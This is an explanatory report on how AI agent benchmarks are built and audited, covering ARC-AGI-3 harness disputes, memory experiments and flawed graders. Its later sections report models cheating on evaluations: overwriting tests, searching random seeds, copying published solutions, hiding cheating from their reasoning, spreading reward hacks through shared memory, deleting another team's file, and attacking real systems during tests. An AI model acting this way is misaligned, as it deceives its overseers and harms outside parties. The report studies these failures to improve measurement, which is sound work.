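
If a task returns unchanged, an agent can do well by repeating its old answer. Lenton and colleagues mention a harness that keeps notes on each ARC-AGI-3 game between runs and has reached the maximum score on the public games, but nobody has tested it on other games. Continual-ARC avoids this problem by repeating rules with new grids. It takes 25 rules from the original ARC puzzles and uses a program to generate new examples of each. Each rule appears eight times over 200 puzzles, often after a long gap.

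The agent starts with only an input grid and a label for the rule. It can request worked examples, losing one point for each, and it also loses one point for each wrong answer. Failing the puzzle loses it 16 points. After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it new grids for the 25 old rules, plus 100 puzzles with rules it hasn't seen. They compare the points it loses with the points the same agent loses when its memory is erased before every puzzle. If the agent loses 10 points without memory and 6 with it, the reduction is 40%.

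| | Qwen3.5-9B, old rules | Qwen3.5-9B, new rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, old rules | GLM-5.3 Flash, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent harness as supplied | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Stored worked examples | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Stored programs | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

Storing the worked examples and showing them again when the rule returned saved more of the budget than the agent harness did, although the harness told the model that tasks would recur and let it write any notes it liked. GLM solved nearly every puzzle in the harness but learned little. With perfect memory it would have used none of the budget once it had met all the rules, but it still used 13.6% on each puzzle it solved, compared with 17.5% when its memory was erased.

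The problem was largely due to the harness. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle and selected them before the next task was specified. GLM received the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write a program for each rule, test it and store it, the saving on old rules rose to 74%. The same instructions had no measurable effect on Qwen, a much smaller model.

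None of the notes or programs measurably helped with new rules, but training Qwen's weights did. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen using Ross and colleagues' imitation learning method, with GLM as the expert. Qwen then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 18. Some of this gain came from learning to cope with the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 31 without the harness, but a rise from 31 to about 50 is still substantial.

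### Learning in files and learning in weights

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that learns only through its context and files is a continual learner. Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, *No Silver Bullets*, is a good test case because it learns so much that way. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or give the agent a learned method of exploration.

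The model's weights still played a part. One of the submissions Frieder selected for ARC-AGI-3 switched after six hours to a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. That training didn't use the test games, but it may have made the model better at exploring games or keeping notes. Frieder concluded that the system's high score came from many design and training choices, and that no single component was decisive.

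ARC Prize describes carrying a lesson from one level to the next as "continual learning", and Frieder's agent easily meets that definition. This is a loose use of the term, because a game's levels share most of their rules and the lessons only have to last until the game ends. To show learning across games, the agent would have to do better on later games with its files from earlier ones than without them.

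Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for storing lessons in files. Retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and training it on a handful of recent episodes can damage its general abilities, whereas a new note works immediately. They accept that agents can learn continually this way, but criticise current agents for doing it badly. Lenton and colleagues instead expect a thin harness to keep moving lessons into the weights. Their main evidence is that only weight training helped with new rules.

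That evidence is suggestive but narrow, because it comes from one small model on the easiest ARC puzzles. The training also gave Qwen far more than notes could, because GLM supplied answers for situations where Qwen was struggling. In other runs GLM wrote notes for Qwen, and these didn't help with new rules, but a 9-billion-parameter model may be bad at applying general advice, and a stronger model might get more out of the same notes.

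Part of the dispute is only about the definition of continual learning. If it means that experience improves later behaviour and that earlier gains survive, the lessons can be stored in either notes or weights. Testers can check what the lessons contribute in both cases, by deleting the notes or restoring the original weights. The substantive question is whether notes can make an agent better at tasks it has never seen, and so far the evidence favours updating the weights.

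One clear advantage of files is that people can read them. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) warns that an unsafe rule may outlast the episode in which an agent learned it. If the rule is in a file, someone can find and delete it, which is much harder when it is spread across billions of weights.

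## Experiments that change the software around a model

In Continual-ARC, GLM took notes on every rule but gained little from them, because its harness usually showed it the wrong notes. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at learning. A tester can check whether the harness is the cause by changing part of it and rerunning the same model on the same tasks.

What the result shows depends on what the tester changes. A harness can give a model memory of what it has seen and thought, tools such as a place to run code, or a strategy for the task. If memory alone turns failure into success, the model must already have the other abilities the task requires. If the tester has to supply a strategy, some of the credit belongs to whoever thought of it. Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI and ARC Prize publicly disagreed about how much memory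 a model should get.

### What the model gets back each turn

At each turn, a reasoning model produces private reasoning and a reply. Partway through ls20, a model might reason that stepping on the object changes the key each time, that the exit needs the third shape, and that it should therefore step on the object twice more and then go right. Its reply might be just "The object changes the key. Left."

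What the model has to work with on the next turn depends on the harness:

| | Official harness, July 2026 | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept |
| Past screens, moves and replies | Kept while they fit | Kept while they fit |
| When the history gets too long | The oldest messages disappear | A shorter version replaces the history |

The first column follows OpenAI's account. In the example, the model would still have its note about the object, but it would have to work out again that it needs two more steps. The method in the bottom right cell, called compaction, lets a model continue from a summary of what came before.

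The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history couldn't hold more than 42 screens. A person takes about 50 actions to finish level 6 of vc33, so a model that played as efficiently would lose the first screens of the level before finishing it. It would also lose any notes from those early turns that it hadn't copied into later replies.

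ARC Prize describes its Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company. The Provider Adapter instead uses features that each company designed for its own models. Testers can read a model's notes with the Standard harness, but they can't read everything the model retains with the adapter, because the reasoning the adapter preserves is "opaque".

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

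ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at the same reasoning settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

People usually quote 62.7% and 99.9%, the best scores with each harness, but these come from different reasoning settings. This hardly matters, because the gap only shrinks from 37 points to 36 when both use maximum effort. Each score comes from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large on the same 55 games.

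Extra reasoning raised Astra's score a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. One explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again every turn, and thinking longer partly makes up for this. Token use is consistent with this explanation. In the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast, according to The Next Web.

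The Next Web also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If that setting switches off private reasoning, retained reasoning can't explain the high score. Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies instead, or compaction may have mattered more than it seems. The comparison is strong evidence that the harness limited Astra's performance, but weaker evidence about which part was responsible.

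### Later models

Models released in October and November 2026 show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard | Higher score listed by ARC Prize | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% | 16.5 |

The Standard scores come from Faisal, who attributes the higher scores of Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra to a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* page confirms the higher scores but doesn't name the harness. Fable's 97.72% is presumably an adapter score too, because it is far above Fable's Standard score. Neither source gives the reasoning settings for these pairs. For GPT-6 Astra, changing the reasoning setting alone moved the Standard score by 24 points, so different settings could explain part of the gaps, though probably not all of Argon's 48-point gap.

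The harness also changes which model looks best. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by about two points in the second column. Fable may write more useful notes or depend less on its private reasoning. All three models score so close to the maximum in the second column that those scores are weak evidence of which model is better at the games.

ARC Prize's list also puts GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the official harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, from the adapter. A reader would wrongly think that one generation of models had closed nearly the whole gap to the maximum. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. With the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in the model. The other 37 points came from the change of harness.

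### OpenAI's experiment in July

The dispute began with GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed could barely play small puzzle games. Its researchers read some of the attempts and at first thought the model wasn't very intelligent, as ARC Prize had thought about earlier models, but then they noticed that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning.

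They built their own version of the harness with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and it used compaction instead of deleting old messages. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The actions still returned only the level number and the screen as text, and nobody told the model how its play would be scored.

On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of human play that the average tester scored 48%, so the two settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of the average tester's to about four-fifths.

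OpenAI says that Sol spent less time thinking before each action and stuck to coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained, and that compaction then raised the score further. But Sol scored 13.3% with neither change and 38.3% with both, so these scores don't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also measured its history limit in tokens rather than characters. This probably made little difference, because nearly all the text is grids, in which one character is about one token.

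Sol's 13.3% score understated its ability to explore and learn, since neither setting contains any information about the games. With its memory restored, Sol still scored 62 points below the maximum, so missing memory was only part of the problem.

OpenAI recommends that developers use its newer programming interface with both settings on, and that people comparing models rely on tests that do the same. This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a model to use in ChatGPT or Codex. It also benefits OpenAI, whose models do better that way, and it would leave testers with no common setup for models from different companies.

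Some of the coverage claimed more than the experiment showed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. Sol had done worse on the semi-private games with the official harness, so it might well have scored below 30% on them with OpenAI's own version of the harness, if OpenAI had been able to run it there.

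### How ARC Prize changed its policy

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had ruled out harnesses for official scores, arguing that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence and not "the amount of human intelligence" that went into a system built for it. People solve the games on first contact, without tools or advice, and the paper argued that a generally intelligent system should need no special help either. The Foundation set up a separate community leaderboard for harness results and warned readers not to treat those scores as progress towards AGI.

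A long game always needs a harness, because some program has to decide what the model sees on each turn. The paper describes its official tests as using no harness, but a program that deletes old messages affects the score as surely as one that summarises them. The prompt affects the score too. When the Foundation reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, it didn't retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000 (ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). Testing the same models with both prompts would have shown how much the instruction about memory changed their scores.

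ARC Prize first replied to OpenAI that official scores use a standard approach, without company-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was fine as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

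The Decoder reads this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It also says ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, ARC Prize wasn't treating the companies equally even under its standard approach.

When it published the Astra results on 3 September, ARC Prize said it would report results from both harnesses from then on. It now states in its testing policy that the two are used to answer different questions, and promises to label each result clearly. Models still get no extra tools by default, not even a way to run code. The change is only a partial reversal, because *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later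 became part of OpenAI's o1 model.

### Harnesses that add tools and strategy

The Foundation's original objection applies more strongly to harnesses that people build for the games. Its evidence came from an early test in which it hired researchers to build general harnesses with three public games in mind (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a version of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without an added harness and 97.1% with one from a team at Duke. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

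*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions from this. The first is that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send its moves correctly, since it needed both to score 97.1%. This seems right, and it rules out one possible explanation for the model's very low score at launch. The second is that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to games its builders haven't seen. The example doesn't support this very well, because the harness did carry over to tr87, which wasn't one of the three games the builders had in mind, though it didn't carry over to every game. The failure on bp35 doesn't show much either, since most people also failed to finish that game.

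Later harnesses did much better. Schema has the model write a program that captures each game's rules and test it against what has happened so far, much as Rodionov's agent does. It reportedly scores about 99% on the public games. The model still has to discover the rules, so the score is some evidence of its world modelling. But the designers supplied the method, which is a large part of learning an unfamiliar game. A model may be able to use this method but not do so unless told to.

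The 99% score also involved rerunning games with low scores. Suppose an agent plays each game perfectly nine times in ten and otherwise scores zero. Its average would be 90%, but rerunning each failure once and keeping the better score would raise it to 99%. A person playing an unfamiliar game for the first time cannot repeat that first attempt.

Other harnesses supply fewer ideas and more memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent whose whole history is saved in a log file. The agent writes short scripts to search the log, then puts its next moves in another file, and a separate program checks and plays them. Over 25 games it wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game. The design comes from PRO-LONG, a research project that found that searching a log this way used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar harness, WorldModeler,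 for about the same score.

If that comparison holds up, a model with a complete record and a way to search it doesn't need instructions to model the rules. The evidence isn't strong, since all three harnesses score so close to the maximum that a real difference between them would be hard to see. Besides restoring memory, running code lets an agent count cells exactly or search thousands of possible routes, which a person playing in the test centre could not do.

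More help from the designers doesn't always improve an agent's performance. Tufa Labs, whose entry won a prize at an earlier stage of the 2026 competition, let its agent write Python and otherwise kept the harness simple. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-made tools hurt performance. The entry also deleted its oldest messages as the game went on, which OpenAI had blamed for some of Sol's trouble. Deleting old messages may do less harm when an agent can keep what it needs in code.

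*ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) provides the clearest case of supplied strategy. An agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 levels of the public games, scored 100% and left manuals behind. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper kind of model, then scored 96.42% with the help of those manuals. No human intelligence went into them, but they change what the score means in much the same way as manuals written by a person would. Flash didn't have to discover what GPT-5.6 had already worked out. Its score is evidence that it can follow good instructions over many moves, much like a score on the running totals task.

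On the same 25 games, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with its memory restored and 100% as Bedi's agent. These scores only partly measure the same thing, because Bedi built the arcade so that agents could learn from one another's play. If this agent had lessons from earlier attempts, its 100% isn't a score for playing the games for the first time, and it is weaker evidence that the first two harnesses hid abilities the model already had.

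### Why public games can't settle the dispute

Anyone can study the public games, so a harness builder can unintentionally fit the design to them. For example, someone who has watched ls20 for an hour might naturally add a tool for finding the shortest path. The replay harness that ARC Prize released is the extreme case, since it gets a perfect score without any understanding of the games. A public score of 99% could come from a good general method, dozens of small decisions that happen to suit these 25 games, or both.

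Subtracting a few points can't correct for this, because it isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize says the reverse in its current testing policy and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's official scores fit the paper's account, but they come from one model on small sets of games, and the relative difficulty may well depend on the model and the harness.

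Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games with the official harness and 100% on the public games with NVIDIA's harness. The Next Web compared these scores directly when it wrote that NVIDIA's harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The harness probably helped a great deal, since Opus 5 had solved only five of the public games when ARC Prize tested it. But the two scores come from different games, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the harness helped. It also doesn't show how much the harness would help Opus 5 on games that NVIDIA's engineers had never seen.

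Hidden games reduce the problem but don't remove it. Frieder's competition system runs on Codex, a general product that OpenAI didn't build for ARC, but adds instructions and training suited to the task. By Chollet's test, Codex is acceptable and the additions are not. There is also no matching run of the same model in a plain harness, so nobody can say how much each part contributed to the system's leaderboard score.

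### Whose score it is

The Next Web concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. It is right about the score, but the distinction is less sharp than that suggests, because OpenAI sells the memory features with the model and any developer can switch them on.

A more useful test is how much knowledge of the game the rest of the system contained. The adapter stores Astra's reasoning and shortens its history, but it contains no information about what a key or an exit is. When Astra finishes nearly every hidden game with this adapter, the exploring, modelling and planning must come from the model, including whatever it learned from practice on similar games before the test. It is therefore fair to credit Astra with those abilities, as long as the claim specifies that it had a working memory of the game. The same argument doesn't apply to Flash and its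 manuals.

A low score supports much weaker conclusions. Astra's 62.7% accurately measured Astra with the Standard harness, but it was far below the limit of Astra's ability to learn new games. A score from a harness that contains no information about the games is better read as a minimum. Before arguing that a model lacks an ability, a tester should try giving it the memory it normally has and, ideally, a way to search its own history.

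OpenAI therefore has the stronger argument about what models can do. The human comparison also supports it, since the people in ARC Prize's test centre remembered what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize is right that a harness can contain its designers' ideas, but retained reasoning and compaction are poor examples of that.

The Standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model does when it has to decide what is worth writing down. People depend on that skill when they hand work from one agent to another, or from an agent to a person. ARC Prize can also read the notes a model writes with the Standard harness and check whether they include the right rule for the key, but it can't see part of what the model carries forward with the adapter.

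## Audits of interactive benchmarks: faulty tasks, shortcuts and leaks

An unsuitable harness can make a capable model look weak, and faults in the benchmark itself can make a score too high or too low. An interactive test has more room for such faults than a list of questions, because its designers have to build an environment, keep it working, recognise success in whatever state the agent leaves behind, and keep the agent away from the answers. Since 2025 several groups have checked how well designers do this, and most found serious problems.

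### Passing by doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

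τ-bench, which simulates customer service, violates the first condition. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, and the grader checks that the booking database has not changed. An agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks without knowing a single rule. Its 38% beat the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. An agent that answers every request by printing out the whole database would get 40%, because in another 2% of tasks the grader only looks for a certain piece of text in the reply.

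The fault mainly helps agents that do too little, much as the 77-hour business trial favoured inactivity. It doesn't make every airline score 38 points too high, since a good agent legitimately earns those points by refusing.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their developers reported results. The table lists the worst cases, with WebArena for comparison:

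| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no job done |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counts as refusing | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looked for a command in a log, not for evidence that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape | About 31 points too high |
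| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as grader | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The SWE-Lancer figure is a score an agent could get, not evidence that any agent on a leaderboard had cheated this way. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of a distorted result, because it comes from rechecking code that an AI system had already produced. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%) had broken. The 28% estimate therefore seems to be based on the agent solving every broken task if it had worked, so the real loss was probably smaller.

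Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench. In trial runs, agents always passed one type of attack, and the team found that they could contact a server directly instead of tricking a web application into doing so. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points, and the checklist as a whole reduced overestimation by about 33 points.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a newer benchmark whose developers applied the checklist themselves. They found shortcuts in pilot runs and closed them. A separate agent now computes every score on data that the tested agent can't reach. The benchmark still lacks a human baseline.

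### Scores that the records can't confirm

Even a careful grader can report a success that nobody can check afterwards. The 2026 paper *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* checks completed runs from five benchmarks against the evidence the benchmarks' developers stored. It labels each run by whether the evidence supports success, contradicts it or is insufficient to decide. Counting all the undecided runs as failures, and then as successes, gives the lowest and highest scores consistent with the records.

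| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Undecided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks with planted attacks) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³ retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |

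The range for AndroidWorld is wide because, for half the runs, the stored files don't include enough of the phone's final state to check the result. Its score could still be correct. The records for τ³ retail, from a later version of τ-bench, are nearly complete, and they show that its score is at least six points too high because the grader sometimes accepted runs in which a required action had failed. AppWorld passed, which suggests that these problems are avoidable.

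### Simulated customers and model judges

In customer-service tests, a language model often plays the customer. If the simulated customer volunteers a detail that the agent should have asked for, the task becomes easier. If it gives the wrong order number, the task may become impossible, and the grader will usually count this as the agent's failure. Comparing the final database with the expected one doesn't show whose mistake it was.

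Simulator errors can also lead to an agent getting credit for tasks it hasn't done, as happened with the simulated household chores. Customer-service tests may have the same problem, but the error rate from the chores can't be used to estimate how often, because that simulator generated the environment's responses rather than a customer's.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends tracing each failure to the task, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent before counting it against the agent. *AgentSuite* automates part of this by checking whether a task's request, environment, expected answer and scoring rules agree. Its developers report that its judgments closely match those of expert reviewers and that flawed tasks can change model evaluation results.

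Language models also serve as graders. WebArena's model grader accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks with no valid answer, which contributed to the overestimate in the table. Reading a whole trajectory to decide whether the agent earned its score is harder. Shao, Chen and colleagues (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, 2026) tested a model judge, GPT-5.5, on runs that people had already labelled. It identified 29 of 38 runs in which the agent had copied its answer from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 legitimate runs.

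The judge missed about a quarter of the copying, so its totals are probably too low. False alarms would matter more on a benchmark where cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, a judge with these error rates would flag 38 of them, along with about 158 honest runs. However, the false-alarm rate comes from only twelve honest runs, too few to estimate it precisely. It must be much lower on some benchmarks, because the same method flagged none of the 820 runs in five other sets.

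### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that agents use

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a program that searches benchmarks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. The most damaging flaws occurred when the grader shared an environment with the agent or relied on output the agent could alter.

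Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks while their program kept attacking them. On four benchmarks, this cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to below 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero within three rounds. The program found no further shortcuts on those two, but a more capable agent might. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, patches stopped the first exploit but a new one worked, because the benchmarks' designs gave the agent access to the grader.

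A shortcut inflates a score only if an agent uses it, so Shao and colleagues looked for three things in each of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks: a shortcut that the benchmark left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result. They didn't count runs in which the agent read a hidden file but made no use of it.

Undeserved credit was concentrated in two benchmarks, Frontier Science and AutoLab. On Frontier Science, 331 of the 494 successful runs (67%) received it, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 did. Among all the other runs, only 76 of 1,855 (4%) did, even though several sets of those runs included only ones that already looked suspicious. The agents in this audit usually solved the tasks legitimately, although most benchmarks can apparently be exploited almost completely.

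Where agents do use a shortcut, the effect can be large. Shao and colleagues measure it as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the five cases where they had a fair comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it is on average.

### Exploits that look like planning

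Some exploits produce the same score as a skilled planner or a good world model. Shao and colleagues built a test in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and has to learn which is best. The game generated its random numbers from a starting value, and the agent tried about 200,000 values until one reproduced the first screen it had seen. From then on it could calculate every outcome, so it always chose the best option without doing the learning that the game was supposed to test.

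In another of their tests, the agent must work out from data which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the assumption. Someone who saw only the higher score might think the method had a good causal model of the environment.

The trajectory from the first test includes a search through starting values, which has nothing to do with learning from payoffs and can't be seen in the score. To recognise the problem, a reviewer also has to know how the game generates its numbers, because the agent's code opens no private files and looks like ordinary programming. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes a similar distinction between checking that a result really occurred and checking what information it depended on, and the agent in the first test passes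 only the first check.

### How often agents cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its own hacking tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in at least some runs, without being prompted to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI calls such figures lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases.

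When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers some support for this approach, since none of the agents in its collection had effectively erased the evidence from their logs. However, an agent that did might never have made it into the collection.

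*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating changes a score by giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Many had looked up published solutions online, which the ordinary prompt apparently didn't forbid. Whether or not this counts as cheating, it means the pass rate doesn't measure hacking ability. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

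Rates depend heavily on the model and the test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, averages results over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. A grader that measured only free space would have marked this as a success.

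These rates suggest that the same flawed benchmark could inflate one company's scores far more than another's. But they can't be used to work out how many points to subtract from a model's score on another benchmark, which may offer more or fewer opportunities.

Cheating can also look like learning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' earlier work. When this shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem, 70% of these agents cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A tester who plotted such a team's scores would see rapid improvement and transfer to new tasks. Rerunning the agents with their memory erased would not expose the cheating, because the gain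 does come from memory.

### Practice that defeats a hidden test

Contamination used to mean that a model had seen test questions in training. In interactive tests, an agent can also get information during the test that the designers didn't mean it to have, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the project's history.

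The older kind of contamination has become harder to detect because a model can benefit from practice without having seen any test item. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes a remark in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, "Green (3)", unprompted. The model may have been drawing on public puzzles and discussions of them, so the remark is not evidence that private puzzles had leaked.

They need not leak for a private test to lose its value. The Foundation describes a simple training loop:

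1. A model invents new tasks in the benchmark's format.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program keeps the correct solutions.
4. Developers train the model on the reasoning behind those solutions, then repeat the process.

If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a model trained on millions of such tasks may have practised something close to almost every private puzzle, leaving it little to work out during the test. The Foundation believes that this happened with its two static benchmarks, whether by accident or on purpose. The colour code fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since training on ordinary public data would also teach a model the code. Testers could learn more by shuffling the numbers, which should lower the score of a model that depends on the familiar code but not of one that works out each rule afresh.

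The Foundation's main defence in ARC-AGI-3 was to make the hidden games unlike the public ones. Memorised solutions are useless on the hidden games, and variations on the public games, however many a developer generates, will miss much of what the hidden set requires. The Foundation also released far fewer examples. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden.

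Developers can still train on similar games with mechanics they invent themselves. The Foundation also acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games will leak, because testing a commercial model requires sending them through the company's interface. And because the public and hidden sets were deliberately made different, a gap between scores on the two is no longer a clear sign of overfitting.

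### Models that recognise the test, and tests that reach the real world

Gemini's remark is also a sign that a model can recognise a benchmark from its format, and Claude Fable 5.2 likewise recognised Vending-Bench 2. Recognising a benchmark can change how a model behaves, which is a particular problem when measuring cheating. A model might follow the rules because it suspects someone is watching, or break them because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still notice that an unfamiliar scenario looks artificial.

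A model that treats its surroundings as only a test may be wrong. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 2026 a model facing an AISI task made unsolvable by a configuration error ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. It also reports that models attacked real people and organisations in other AISI tests. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agents also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Testers therefore need to check an environment's boundary as carefully as its tasks and grader.

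## What a valid interactive measurement requires

If a benchmark's tasks work, its grader is accurate, and the agent neither cheats nor knows the answers in advance, a score of 60% means that the agent succeeded at 60% of the tasks. Concluding that the agent is good at planning also requires evidence that success on these tasks depends mainly on planning.

This is the problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. With 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested concepts. In 61% of cases the ability had several parts, which Bean and colleagues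 recommend measuring separately. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

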